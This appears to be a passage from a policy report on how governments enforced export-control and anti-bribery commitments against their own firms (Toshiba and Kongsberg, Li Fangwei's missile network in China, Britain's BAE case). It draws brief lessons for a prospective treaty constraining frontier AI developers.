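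The time limit does not fully explain why the fine was so small. According to Nomos Corporation's summary, the old law allowed a fine of up to three times the shipment's value, which would have been about 70 million yen for the cutter heads. In 1989 the same court fined another exporter, Prometron Techniques, 5 million yen for sales that included hafnium wire worth 22 million yen, according to a list of later cases published by the National Academies. In the Toshiba case, the judges noted that the two managers had followed orders and not sought personal gain, that Hayashi had disliked the plan, and that the company had already lost business. They also thought it unfair to punish only subordinates when others involved would merely leave their posts.

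Japan did more to prevent a repeat. In 1987 its parliament gave MITI explicit power to restrict exports for international security, which removed the doubt created by the 1969 ruling. It raised both the maximum prison term and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five, lengthened the maximum export ban from one year to three, and made attempted violations punishable. MITI's export-control staff grew from 40 to 103. But MITI kept control of the system, and a senior Foreign Ministry official told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "entirely up to them" whether his ministry saw a case. The newspaper suggested that officials might relax again once American pressure eased. Nearly three years after the affair, Nomos Corporation still judged the controls far more rigorous than ever before.

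### Norway's admission and the end of Kongsberg

Norwegian officials learned of Kongsberg's role at the CoCom meeting in January 1987, and they too were sceptical. Defence minister Johan Jørgen Holst later explained that the Americans had raised false alarms before. The trade ministry checked Kongsberg's export applications and found nothing wrong, because the company had falsified them. But the foreign ministry referred the matter to the public prosecutor on 27 February, and the police began investigating in early March. At the end of the month the investigators flew to the United States to hear the evidence, and shortly afterwards they confirmed the accusation.

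Norway took two or three months to get as far as Japan did in about a year. The comparison makes Norway look slightly better than it should, because the Americans had better evidence by January 1987 than when they first approached Tokyo. Norway also had a more independent check on its trade ministry, since the police and prosecutors took over the case before press coverage forced the government to act.

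King's College London's case study states that Kongsberg's links to the Norwegian state "made investigators reluctant to dig deeper", but gives no evidence for this. In the spring of 1987 the police charged only one person, Bernhard John Green, a British sales manager at the company, which infuriated members of Congress. According to Wicken, the only available offence was giving the trade ministry false information, and Green had signed the applications. The head of his division had just left, and the new head did not know about the forgeries. Other employees almost certainly knew what the company was selling, but they could not be charged for knowing about it.

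The police also showed little sign of reluctance in what they did next. They collected 10,000 pages of company records and examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974. In October they reported that the sales of 112 of these had broken CoCom's rules, and by then they had charged three people. Wicken regards only 17 of the 141 as a serious transfer of technology, since many of the others were three-axis models that governments routinely licensed if a company asked. He adds that the inquiry had a political purpose, because a thorough investigation would weaken the case for American sanctions. His study relies largely on published material and comes from an institute attached to Norway's defence college, so it may be too favourable to the authorities. Still, the violations made public far outnumbered those Washington had alleged, which one would not expect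 from a cover-up.

State ownership probably did more to protect Kongsberg before the scandal than after it. The company was Norway's leading high-technology firm and had powerful political allies. The industry ministry, which formally owned it, seldom interfered. The trade ministry in practice left export control to the company. In the early 1960s a defence procurement office had complained that military companies tended to direct the government rather than the reverse.

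Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk had ceased to exist in its old form by the end of 1987, mostly because of financial trouble rather than as punishment for the sales. The division that made the controllers had lost money almost every year and was struggling to survive when it signed the Toshiba contract. Kongsberg closed it in 1985, before anyone in Norway had heard the American accusation. The whole company was also failing, and in autumn 1987 it reached a settlement with its creditors. What remained was renamed Norsk Forsvarsteknologi (Norwegian Defence Technology) because the scandal had made the old name impossible to market in the United States. The scandal may also have worsened the company's finances, because the Pentagon had stopped signing new contracts with Kongsberg in June.

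The Norwegian government shut down Kongsberg's trading company, including the Moscow office, barred everyone who had taken part in the sales from working for Kongsberg again, and ended the firm's business with the Soviet bloc. It also proposed a law extending the time limit for prosecuting export offences from two years to ten. These were substantial steps for a government that owned the company, but it gave up little by closing businesses that had already failed or lost their market.

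### How much the sales harmed Western security

The demand for sanctions rested largely on claims about submarines. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion on detection equipment to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that Western forces could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and now had to come within ten. Estimates of the total damage vary too widely to be of much use. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion.

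Other evidence suggested a smaller effect. Toshiba delivered the machines only in 1983 and 1984, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after that. In March 1987 Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who oversaw submarine warfare for the US Navy, attributed the improvement to the submarines' redesigned equipment and hulls. Jarl Johnsen, a Norwegian defence researcher who had advised his government's technical committee on the case, said the Americans had overstated the consequences, though the committee's head toned down his remarks. The Tokyo court found no proof that the transaction had interfered with international peace and security.

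Both sides had reasons to distort the facts. Japanese and Norwegian officials wanted the damage to look small. The Pentagon's export-control office was fighting a proposal in Congress to loosen export rules, and the affair gave the office a strong argument. The CIA officer recalled that many people in the Defense Department had used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines. The sales may well have helped the Soviet navy, but nobody has shown by how much.

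The companies had broken the rules regardless of this uncertainty, because they had exported machines with more than two axes and lied about them. But the uncertainty gave their governments a respectable argument against heavy penalties.

### The fight over sanctions in Washington

Congress took up the affair while working on a trade bill, when many members were angry about Japan's large trade surplus. Several members smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of reporters. In June 1987 one of the proposals to punish the companies or claim compensation passed 415 to 1. Soon afterwards the Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba Corporation products for two to five years.

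In July Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency three-day trip to Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says* quotes him calling the sale an "unforgivable criminal act" and blaming "a handful of irresponsible individuals". He promised prosecutions, tougher laws and more inspectors, hoping to persuade Congress to spare Toshiba Corporation. The Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, made similar promises in a letter to President Reagan and had it sent to members of Congress. Holst went to lobby them in person. Norway argued that its own courts should deal with Kongsberg, and Holst described sanctions as "an absolutely impossible way for allies to deal with each other". Like Toshiba, Kongsberg risked losing American business, because it hoped to sell Penguin missiles to the US Navy.

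The Reagan administration sided with both governments. In a statement of 18 September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House opposed the sanctions bills because it saw weak national export controls as the real problem and held allied governments responsible for fixing them. It welcomed the reforms that Japan had passed and Norway was about to introduce. Commerce secretary Malcolm Baldrige argued that Japan should decide how to punish Toshiba.

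In August 1987 the CIA told the administration that it had strong but inconclusive evidence against Toshiba Corporation itself, which appeared to have been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. This accusation was more dangerous than the earlier one because Tokyo's main argument against sanctions was that the parent company had known nothing about its subsidiary's crime. The Japanese government promised a complete investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing. The denial may have been justified, since General Colin Powell reportedly left a briefing unconvinced, though the Pentagon's own intelligence agency agreed with the CIA. Still, the Japanese government cleared the parent company within two months, whereas it had taken about a year to investigate the earlier accusation, which turned out to be true.

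Toshiba paid one law firm, Mudge Rose, $4.3 million for a year's work on its defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*, and Senator John Heinz said the whole defence campaign cost more than $9 million. Most of the firm's fees went on a private investigation that cleared the parent company and on a strict export control plan, which helped win over the Reagan administration. MITI later promoted the plan as a model for other companies. Senator Jake Garn, who led the push for sanctions, said that Japanese officials and members of parliament, Toshiba executives and Reagan administration officials had all lobbied him for months. American distributors of Toshiba products warned him that 100,000 American jobs would disappear. IBM and AT&T opposed the sanctions because they needed Toshiba's components.

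The campaign protected most of Toshiba's American business. The trade act that Congress passed in August 1988 directed the president to impose sanctions for three years, but only Toshiba Machine faced a complete ban on its sales. For Toshiba Corporation, Congress replaced the general import ban with a restriction on purchases by the US government, and added exemptions for national security and other reasons. The Los Angeles Times put the parent company's government sales at about $100 million a year and its total American sales at $10 billion. Wrubel cites much lower press estimates of $2.3 billion and $4 billion for the total, but even on the lowest figure the restriction threatened less than a twentieth of Toshiba's American business. A note in the U.S. Code shows that the act also barred the US government from buying from Kongsberg's trading company, which Norway had already closed.

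Heinz concluded from the outcome that "up to a point crime does pay". Congress was tougher on future offenders, amending the U.S. Code to extend sanctions for serious violations after 23 August 1988 to the offender's parent company, affiliates and subsidiaries. That would have made it harder to protect a parent company by blaming its subsidiary.

The affair suggests that access to a large foreign market can influence a home government. The United States accounted for about 38% of Japan's total trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3%, and a Japanese trade official told The Christian Science Monitor that Japanese companies were more concerned about the American reaction than about the security danger. But the timing does not prove that the threat to sales was decisive, because Japan opened its investigation in April and imposed the export ban in May, before either vote on sanctions. By then it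 also faced better evidence, bad publicity and a personal appeal from the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to his Japanese counterpart. Japan also relied on the United States for its defence.

Market pressure also had limits. It made Japan stop defending Toshiba Machine, whose offence had become undeniable, but gave the government a stronger reason to defend Toshiba Corporation, which had far more to lose. US customers and distributors then helped soften the penalty, because a ban would have hurt them too. A frontier AI developer could expect similar help if foreign companies had built its models into their products. A treaty that used loss of market access as a penalty would therefore have to account for opposition inside the countries imposing that penalty.

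## China and the missile suppliers linked to Li Fangwei

Japan had obvious reasons to defend Toshiba, one of its best-known companies. Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, was a little-known businessman in the Chinese port of Dalian who sold missile materials to Iran. American officials began complaining to Beijing about his company in February 2006, but he was almost certainly still in business in October 2018. Chinese officials said privately that they were punishing the company, while publicly condemning the United States for imposing sanctions. There are signs that China jailed Li in about 2019, but his associates allegedly kept trading until 2022.

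### What Li sold and which rules applied

Li, a metallurgical engineer, founded LIMMT Economic and Trade Company in 1998. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes him as a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. He sold gyroscopes and accelerometers, which help track a missile's motion, as well as high-strength steel, aluminium alloy and graphite. Some dense graphites can withstand the heat inside a rocket nozzle or on the tip of a warhead. In *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*, her testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lincy (2021) reports that the US State Department concluded in 2019 that Li had helped Iran make its missiles more accurate, longer-ranged and more lethal.

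The main international rules on missile-related exports come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries that share a list of controlled goods but have no system for checking compliance. In November 2000, China promised the United States that it would not help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it issued export regulations and a control list modelled on the regime's. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) describes the 2000 promise as a political commitment, so breaking it would not make China legally responsible under international law.

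UN sanctions on Iran bound China. China voted for the fourth set in June 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. The Diplomat's *Wanted*, by two researchers at King's College London, reports allegations that Li's network supplied Iran's missile programme in defiance of the UN sanctions. If the allegations are true, Li's trade conflicted with rules that China had accepted, as well as with American law.

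### What Chinese officials told the Americans

Much of the evidence on China's response comes from leaked American cables, which give US diplomats' accounts of what Chinese officials said. A cable from the U.S. Department of State (2009) dates the first complaints about LIMMT to February 2006. American presidents also asked Beijing in person to act against Li, according to the German broadcaster DW.

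In June 2008 Zhang Junan, a foreign ministry official, told American diplomats that China was at the "final stage of punishing" LIMMT. According to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Additional Information on LIMMT Shared with China* (2008), he said that customs had confiscated goods, that LIMMT no longer legally existed and that the commerce ministry had agreed to stop Li from registering new companies. He called the investigation China's "number one case" of its kind. But he also said that the authorities lacked the evidence to prosecute Li, who understood export law thoroughly, and that they had "never come across anyone quite like this before."

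At least some of this seems to have been true. The Diplomat's researchers found that Li used the names of his mother, other relatives or possibly associates on later business licences, presumably because he could no longer use his own. But the closure of LIMMT may have done him little harm. Zhang explained that LIMMT had lost its right to trade because it had not applied to renew its annual licence, and Li was in the habit of letting licences lapse after the United States sanctioned a company. He then carried on under another name.

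In November 2008 the United States warned China that Li was planning to send gyroscopes and accelerometers to Iran. By March 2009 it had information that the sale was still planned and that Li wanted an Iranian delegation to carry the parts home in travel bags, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *State Department Cables*. A Chinese official promised "necessary measures". In April, after Washington sanctioned six more entities linked to LIMMT, another official replied that "China's business is its own business", according to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China Informed of LIMMT Alias Designations* (2009).

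That September the United States circulated a paper on China's record to the members of the missile regime, the U.S. Department of State's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (2009). The paper stated that LIMMT was still selling to Iran, and that Chinese officials usually responded to complaints by noting them, promising to refer them to the proper authorities and giving little further information. In another case the Americans urged China to use its catch-all controls, which allow a government to stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer is suspect. Chinese officials answered that these controls "are not meant to catch everything".

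Chinese officials could be more receptive when relations with the United States were good. In December 2009, a foreign ministry official cited the momentum from President Obama's recent visit and promised to "actively cooperate" over another company's attempt to sell gyroscopes to Pakistan, according to a cable published by Dawn as *China Informed of Chinese Firm's Actions to Provide Gyroscopes to Pakistan*.

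### The objection to American law

Meanwhile, the United States acted under its own law, first sanctioning LIMMT in 2004. On 7 April 2009, the Manhattan district attorney indicted Li on 118 counts for misusing New York banks, and the federal government sanctioned him personally the same day. Federal prosecutors brought a second indictment on 28 April 2014, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. According to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*, prosecutors alleged that from 2006 onwards his front companies had made 165 American transactions, with a total value of $8.5 million. He also sold an American firm 20 tons of graphite after his first indictment.

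Prosecutors also seized $6.9 million (Reuters, 2014). Li kept his money in Chinese banks, but those banks had accounts at American banks, and US law allowed prosecutors to take the money from those accounts. *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2023) describes this method as powerful and rarely used.

The day after the United States announced these measures, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang said that China "resolutely opposes" the use of American domestic law to sanction Chinese companies or individuals, and warned that doing so would damage cooperation on non-proliferation. He also said that anyone who broke China's own export laws would be "severely punished", according to East Idaho News' *China Raps US After $5M Bounty Placed on Alleged Weapons Supplier*. Nine years later, outsiders were still relying on circumstantial evidence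 to judge whether China had punished Li.

Qin's objection was a serious legal position, because the United States was penalizing a man in China for selling goods to Iran, and its jurisdiction rested largely on payments that had passed through American banks. China has also been consistent. In 2021 it put the objection into law through a set of commerce ministry rules and an Anti-Sanctions Law, both described in WilmerHale's *China, the United States, and the Rivalry Over the Imposition of Unilateral Trade Sanctions* (2024). In June 2026, after Washington had sanctioned nine people and entities for allegedly helping Iran buy military supplies, a spokesman said that such measures had no basis in international law and no authorization from the UN Security Council (Zhao, *China opposes US sanctions over Iran-related claims*, China Daily, 2026).

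Still, China could reject American jurisdiction and pursue Li under Chinese law, and Zhang said that China was investigating LIMMT. Outsiders could not easily check this because China rarely publishes the results of such investigations, and one that finds too little evidence looks much like one that nobody is pursuing. *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?* (Lieggi, 2010) found that China had publicly identified only a few export-control violations since 2002. The lack of an announced prosecution is therefore weak evidence that officials did nothing.

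Zhang's warning about sanctions was ambiguous too. He said that new ones would make it impossible for his ministry to keep the cooperation of "other Chinese agencies" that objected to American policy. He may have been honestly describing a divided bureaucracy, or trying to gain time. The United States waited almost eight months, until February 2009, to sanction LIMMT again, and Li was arranging new shipments in the meantime. This doesn't show whether Zhang was right, because earlier American sanctions were already in force. But for three years before the first indictment, the Americans had been asking Beijing to investigate and stop LIMMT on its own, and the objection to American law does not explain why it failed to do so under China's own export rules.

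### Li's reported arrest and the trade that continued

By 2018 there was evidence of some local enforcement. Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records to show that Li's network had sued Chinese companies in 2015 and 2016 to make them complete sales, even where the goods posed a proliferation risk or local export-control authorities had intervened. Some officials were evidently trying to stop the trade, and Li was using the civil courts to get around them. In September 2018 local authorities ordered his graphite company, Sinotech Dalian, to stop operating, but on environmental grounds.

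A German documentary released in 2023 suggested that China had arrested Li in 2019. Li's older brother told undercover journalists that he could not reach Li, and a neighbour in Dalian said Li was in jail. An edit to Li's Chinese Wikipedia page reported his imprisonment but disappeared after about half an hour. American officials who had often spoken about him stopped at about that time. Krzyzaniak calls this evidence circumstantial.

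Arnold and Salisbury go further and argue that Li probably went to prison under a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing. Their article is not fully independent of the film, because Arnold, a former FBI analyst, first told journalists who worked on the documentary about Li, as they recount in their book *The Chinese Phantom* (Giesen, Grüll and colleagues, 2023). As late as June 2021, Lincy testified that China did not appear to have pressured Li to stop. If China did jail him, it kept this quiet enough to mislead a specialist, and no outsider has established the charge. Secrecy would have let Beijing remove a source of friction without seeming to obey Washington.

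In May 2023 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Xiangjiang Qiao, an associate of Li's who allegedly worked for Sinotech Dalian. It accused him of helping to supply Iran with missile-grade graphite from at least March 2019 until September 2022. The accusation is unproven, and the two bank transfers it describes were for only several thousand dollars each. The film-makers found Sinotech's factory deserted and full of rusty machinery in August 2021. But a satellite image from that October shows a truck beside the warehouse, and Chinese records from 2023 list the company as active, with at least eight employees. Li's younger brother owned 76% of it.

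China says it closed LIMMT in 2008 and barred Li from registering new companies, but he carried on through firms in other people's names. A decade later, China may have jailed Li but left his graphite company open.

### Other complaints, and the better record of state firms

Li was an extreme case, but Beijing's response to him was not unusual. The State Department's 2023 report stated that the United States had raised a number of missile-related cases with China during 2022 and that "most of these cases remain unresolved". That year the department also announced that it would stop covering China's missile promise in these reports, citing information in a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) notes that the 2024 and 2025 reports did not mention the subject, but given the 2023 announcement, this is not evidence of improvement. In April 2026 another State Department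 report named entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

These are American judgements, some of them based on secret intelligence, and the United States, as China's rival, has reasons to criticize it. But official US reports also indicate that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 summary. Companies and individuals based in China account for the continuing trade.

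Large state-owned firms had led the exports of the 1980s and early 1990s. Lieggi attributes the change to American pressure, Beijing's growing belief that the spread of such weapons also threatened China, and its desire to look like a responsible power. Access to the American market also mattered to some firms. The United States sanctioned NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, eight times between 2002 and 2005. NORINCO then worked with Chinese ministries and outside experts to improve its export checks, and in 2008 American officials praised its efforts.

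The improvement was incomplete. In 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang, part of the state-owned missile manufacturer CASIC, for selling Iran more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors. In 2022 the State Department imposed missile sanctions on units of CASIC and CASC, another large state aerospace company. Even so, the firms that most resembled national champions appear to have changed more than the obscure traders did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if only prestige mattered, but Beijing can give orders to a state-owned company, and such a company may have foreign business to lose.

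### Why Beijing tolerated an obscure supplier

Li's firms were not national champions. His network reportedly earned $10 million from trade with Iran between 2009 and 2013, too little to matter to the Chinese economy. Arnold and Salisbury also note that he supplied Iran rather than China, which made him easier for China to give up than an agent buying technology for the Chinese state.

China's weak capacity to enforce export controls partly explains why Li stayed in business. In 2010 the commerce ministry had only eight to ten people working on export licences. Li's firms were also hard to identify. The 2009 indictment described five false letterheads, according to King's College London (2013), and the Americans sometimes asked Beijing to act against companies that had closed or had never existed. But researchers at King's College London, working partly from Chinese government databases,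 matched the 26 company names in the 2014 indictment to 12 real firms, all of which used at least one of the same two addresses. The Chinese government, which called Li its most important case and was "watching him closely", could have done the same.

From 2008 onwards, indifference is a better explanation. The State Department's 2009 paper blamed a "lack of political will" and suggested that some Chinese officials cared less about missile exports than about nuclear, chemical or biological ones. The three companies China publicly punished between 2006 and 2008 had all exported chemical-related goods, which is consistent with this. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted enough effort to the problem for 20 years and that "over time it becomes a choice".

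Resentment of American jurisdiction probably made officials even less willing to act, because punishing Li openly after an American indictment would have looked like submission. Local political connections, a possibility Arnold and Salisbury mention, may also have protected him. In 2014 a House committee required a US intelligence report on Chinese support for his sales, but there is no public evidence that Beijing directed the sales.

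Any government would find it harder to claim ignorance about a frontier AI developer, because such companies are few, large and well known. It could still fail to act against one that broke an international limit if it thought the limit mainly served other countries. A treaty would weaken the objection that the rule was only another country's law. But UN sanctions on Iran already bound China while Li was trading, and he stayed in business for years.

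## Britain, BAE and the anti-bribery treaty that forbids economic excuses

Unlike CoCom and the missile regime, the main treaty against bribery abroad specifies which reasons for sparing a company are unacceptable. In December 2006 Britain nonetheless ended a criminal investigation into sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Europe's biggest military contractor, citing national security, which the treaty does not mention. The United States later convicted BAE of related offences and fined it $400 million.

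### What the convention requires

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention (1997) requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official for business. The OECD's members, mostly wealthy market economies, compete for the same export contracts. If one government prosecutes its own exporters, the contracts may go to a country that does not, so each government has a reason to be lenient.

Article 5 of the treaty leaves investigation and prosecution to each country's own "rules and principles", but adds that they "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by "the potential effect upon relations with another State" or by "the identity of the natural or legal persons involved". Prosecutors may therefore drop a case because the evidence is weak, but not to protect a company that is important to the national economy.

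The convention also reduces each country's control over cases against its own companies. Article 4 requires every party to be able to prosecute bribery that takes place even partly on its territory. If several parties have jurisdiction and one of them asks, they must consult on which should prosecute, and the home government has no priority. Article 9 requires parties to help each other's investigations and forbids them to refuse because of bank secrecy. Under Article 12, they review one another's performance through the Working Group on Bribery, which publishes its findings but cannot impose penalties. Unlike CoCom's rules, the convention's obligations are legally binding, so a country that breached them would be responsible under international law.

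### How the BAE investigation ended

Since the mid-1980s BAE had been the main contractor for Al Yamamah, a series of agreements under which Britain supplied Saudi Arabia with military aircraft. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), an independent British prosecutor, began investigating possible bribery in July 2004. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the Working Group's report on the affair, noted that serious allegations had gone uninvestigated since 2001 and that prosecutors had weighed the national economic interest when deciding not to open a case.

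The High Court of Justice's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) describes what followed in detail. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers wrote to the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, a government minister who supervised the SFO. They objected to the investigation for two reasons that Article 5 forbids: that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia, and that it would almost inevitably lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade, a planned sale of Typhoon fighters.

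Goldsmith asked the rest of the government for its views and reminded it of Article 5. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied that considerations such as the Typhoon sale and counter-terrorism might still be relevant to an "early view" of whether the investigation was viable. In January 2006 Goldsmith and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided that the investigation should continue.

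That summer the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. In response, Saudi representatives told Tony Blair's chief of staff that unless Britain stopped the investigation, Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The campaigners who later went to court attributed the threat to Prince Bandar bin Sultan. The government did not dispute this, though the judges noted that the prince had not been able to give his own account.

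British prosecutors resisted at first. In October Goldsmith's office wrote that it would be wrong to drop a sound case because of the Saudi threat, and Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, observed that the government was repeating its arguments from the previous year. Wardle then met three times with the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who told him that "British lives on British streets were at risk". On 8 December Blair wrote to Goldsmith, urging him to reconsider. Blair acknowledged Article 5 and presented national security as his main concern, but he also mentioned the "critical difficulty" that the investigation was causing for the Typhoon negotiations.

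Wardle had been considering whether BAE might plead guilty to limited corruption charges. At a meeting with Goldsmith on 11 December, Blair's side objected that a plea was unlikely to reduce the offence to the Saudi royal family. Wardle ended the investigation three days later and announced that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

The fear of terrorism seems to have been real, at least within the SFO. Garlick, who had doubted the government's warnings in October, asked in December how the SFO could justify an investigation that "caused another 7/7" (the London bombings of July 2005). Goldsmith also had doubts about the evidence. BAE maintained that the Saudi state had approved its payments, which might have made them lawful commissions under the English law of the time. The judges warned that it would be unfair to assume BAE could have been proved guilty. But the government was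 already pressing to end the investigation before the Saudi threat, partly on grounds that the convention ruled out.

### The gap in Article 5

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision in court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled it unlawful because Wardle had not shown that he had done everything reasonable to resist the threat. The court examined Article 5 at length but did not decide whether he had complied with it.

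The judges rejected the campaigners' argument that, because the convention does not mention national security, prosecutors could not consider it. Article 5 preserves each country's own rules on prosecution, and Britain's code allowed prosecutors to consider security. International courts are also reluctant to read a treaty as limiting a state's right to protect itself unless the text is clear, and governments have a duty to protect their citizens' lives.

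The judges then explained how this reading could make Article 5 useless. A country's security depends partly on cooperation with other states, which depends on good relations. A foreign government that wants to protect its officials will make the most effective threat it can, and a powerful one can threaten to withhold intelligence. The investigating government can then say it is worried about terrorism, not about the relationship. If it can always do so, the judges wrote, "Article 5 seems to have little, if any, utility".

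They proposed borrowing the defence of necessity from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state can use this defence only if breaking its obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, and it loses the defence if it helped to create the danger. It also cannot be the only judge of whether it has met these conditions. Britain would therefore have had to show that only ending the investigation could have protected its essential interest. But the judges left the final interpretation to the Working Group, partly because all the parties needed to apply the same one.

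The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling on 30 July 2008. According to New Law Journal's *Constitutional law* (2008), Lord Bingham held that the question was whether Wardle had acted within the discretion Parliament gave him, not whether he had alternatives. Bingham also doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise.

The Lords also declined to interpret Article 5. Parliament had never made it part of British law, so Wardle could lawfully have ignored it. Earlier cases had allowed judges to check an official's reading of a treaty that he claimed to be following, but the Lords treated this case as different because there was no case law on Article 5. Wardle had also said that he would have ended the investigation even if Article 5 had forbidden it. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, Lord Brown also reasoned that a ruling by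 a British court would have restricted the government's part in the Working Group's efforts to agree on an interpretation.

The Working Group's examiners in turn thought a report on one country was the wrong place to interpret Article 5. *The Corner House Case and the Incomplete Incorporation* (Rose, 2012) argues that the Lords had misunderstood the group, which relies on peer pressure and was never meant to act as a court. It had not issued an authoritative interpretation of the article and seemed unlikely to. Both courts had thus deferred to a body that did not want to decide what the article meant, and nobody ruled on whether Britain had broken the convention.

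Rose suggests a narrower reading of the article. Harm to security cooperation with another country presumably counts as an effect on relations, which prosecutors must disregard, but they could consider whether a trial would reveal their own state's secrets. This distinction would have counted against Britain, but it would help less against an AI developer, whose government could claim that the company's models were themselves vital to defence. A treaty on AI would therefore need to define any security exception instead of leaving it unmentioned.

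### Peer review and the change in British law

The Working Group expressed serious concern within weeks of the decision to end the BAE investigation, and in March 2007 the OECD (2007) announced a further examination of Britain. The group's members had long been frustrated by Britain's outdated bribery laws, and Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) described them as "particularly incensed" by the decision.

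Examiners from Canada and France visited London in April 2008. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that national security could be a valid reason for dropping the case, and asked how carefully the British authorities had tested that justification. They found that the SFO had never consulted the security services directly. It had relied on the ambassador, who, according to BAE's own submission, had been involved in the Typhoon negotiations. The public statements about the security services' views showed that the threat was real, but not how likely Saudi Arabia was to carry it out.

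The OECD report also concluded that the government had made too little effort to find alternatives to dropping the case or to keep arguments the treaty forbids away from prosecutors. Officials had told the Saudis that the SFO was independent, but apparently not after the threat. The examiners found no evidence that Britain had considered consulting its security allies or seeking support from other governments. In June 2007 Blair had said publicly that continuing the investigation would have led to the loss of "thousands" of British jobs. The report recommended that Britain consider reopening the case if circumstances changed.

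This was strong criticism, but the Working Group could do little to enforce it. It asked for quarterly reports on new legislation and warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. The OECD (2008) reported that Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for foreign bribery in the ten years since ratifying the convention.

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. The Act made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery on their behalf. It also ended the requirement for the Attorney General's consent to bribery prosecutions, which removed one route for political interference. Peer review probably contributed to the reform but was not enough on its own, as the group had been urging Britain to fix its laws since 1999.

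The Act left out Article 5. Prosecutors added the article's prohibitions to their guidance, but Rose notes that this guidance ranked below the Code for Crown Prosecutors, which still listed harm to international relations as a reason not to prosecute. The Working Group repeated its concerns in May 2011.

### The American prosecution

The day before Wardle ended the investigation, Garlick warned that American or Swiss authorities might take up the case. In June 2007, BAE announced that the US Justice Department was investigating the company. BAE settled with both the Justice Department and the SFO in February 2010, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

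BAE pleaded guilty in Washington the following month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million* shows that the company admitted conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery controls and to break American arms-export laws, but was not convicted of bribery. The United States could prosecute BAE because, as City AM's *BAE pleads guilty and pays fine* explains, the company had promised in 2000, while seeking to expand in the country, to comply with American anti-bribery rules. It had also failed to disclose commissions as American export-licensing law required.

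The plea still made public some of what the SFO had been looking for. BAE had provided "substantial benefits" to a Saudi official with influence over fighter purchases, and had not properly checked more than $5 million in related expenses. It had also agreed to send more than £10 million and a further $9 million to an intermediary's Swiss account, knowing that some of the money would probably reach the official. The company had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

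In Britain, BAE agreed to pay £30 million and admit one accounting offence over payments to an adviser in Tanzania, according to Defense Mirror's *BAE Systems fined 400 million in U S*. No British court tried the Saudi allegations. The American fine was worth about £267 million, nearly nine times the British payment.

Overlapping jurisdiction therefore made up for part of Britain's withdrawal. The American case depended on BAE's business in the United States, and Washington punished the company mainly for deceiving American officials. The Justice Department also had British help, and thanked the SFO for "significant assistance". A foreign prosecutor might achieve much less against a company that did no business in the prosecutor's country and whose home government withheld the evidence.

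### Enforcement by other countries and the American retreat

Other parties to the convention also rarely enforced it. Transparency International's *Mixed messages on fighting foreign bribery, says TI report* (2008) found significant enforcement by 16 governments and little or none by 18, including Japan and Britain. The organisation's 2022 assessment, which used different categories, covered 47 exporting countries and rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers.

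Some governments have since penalized their national champions. Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, agreed in 2017 to pay Britain £497 million over bribery abroad. In 2020 the aircraft manufacturer Airbus agreed to pay €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States. Both companies avoided conviction in Britain through agreements that suspended their prosecution. American authorities took part in both settlements, so these cases do not show what the European governments would have done alone.

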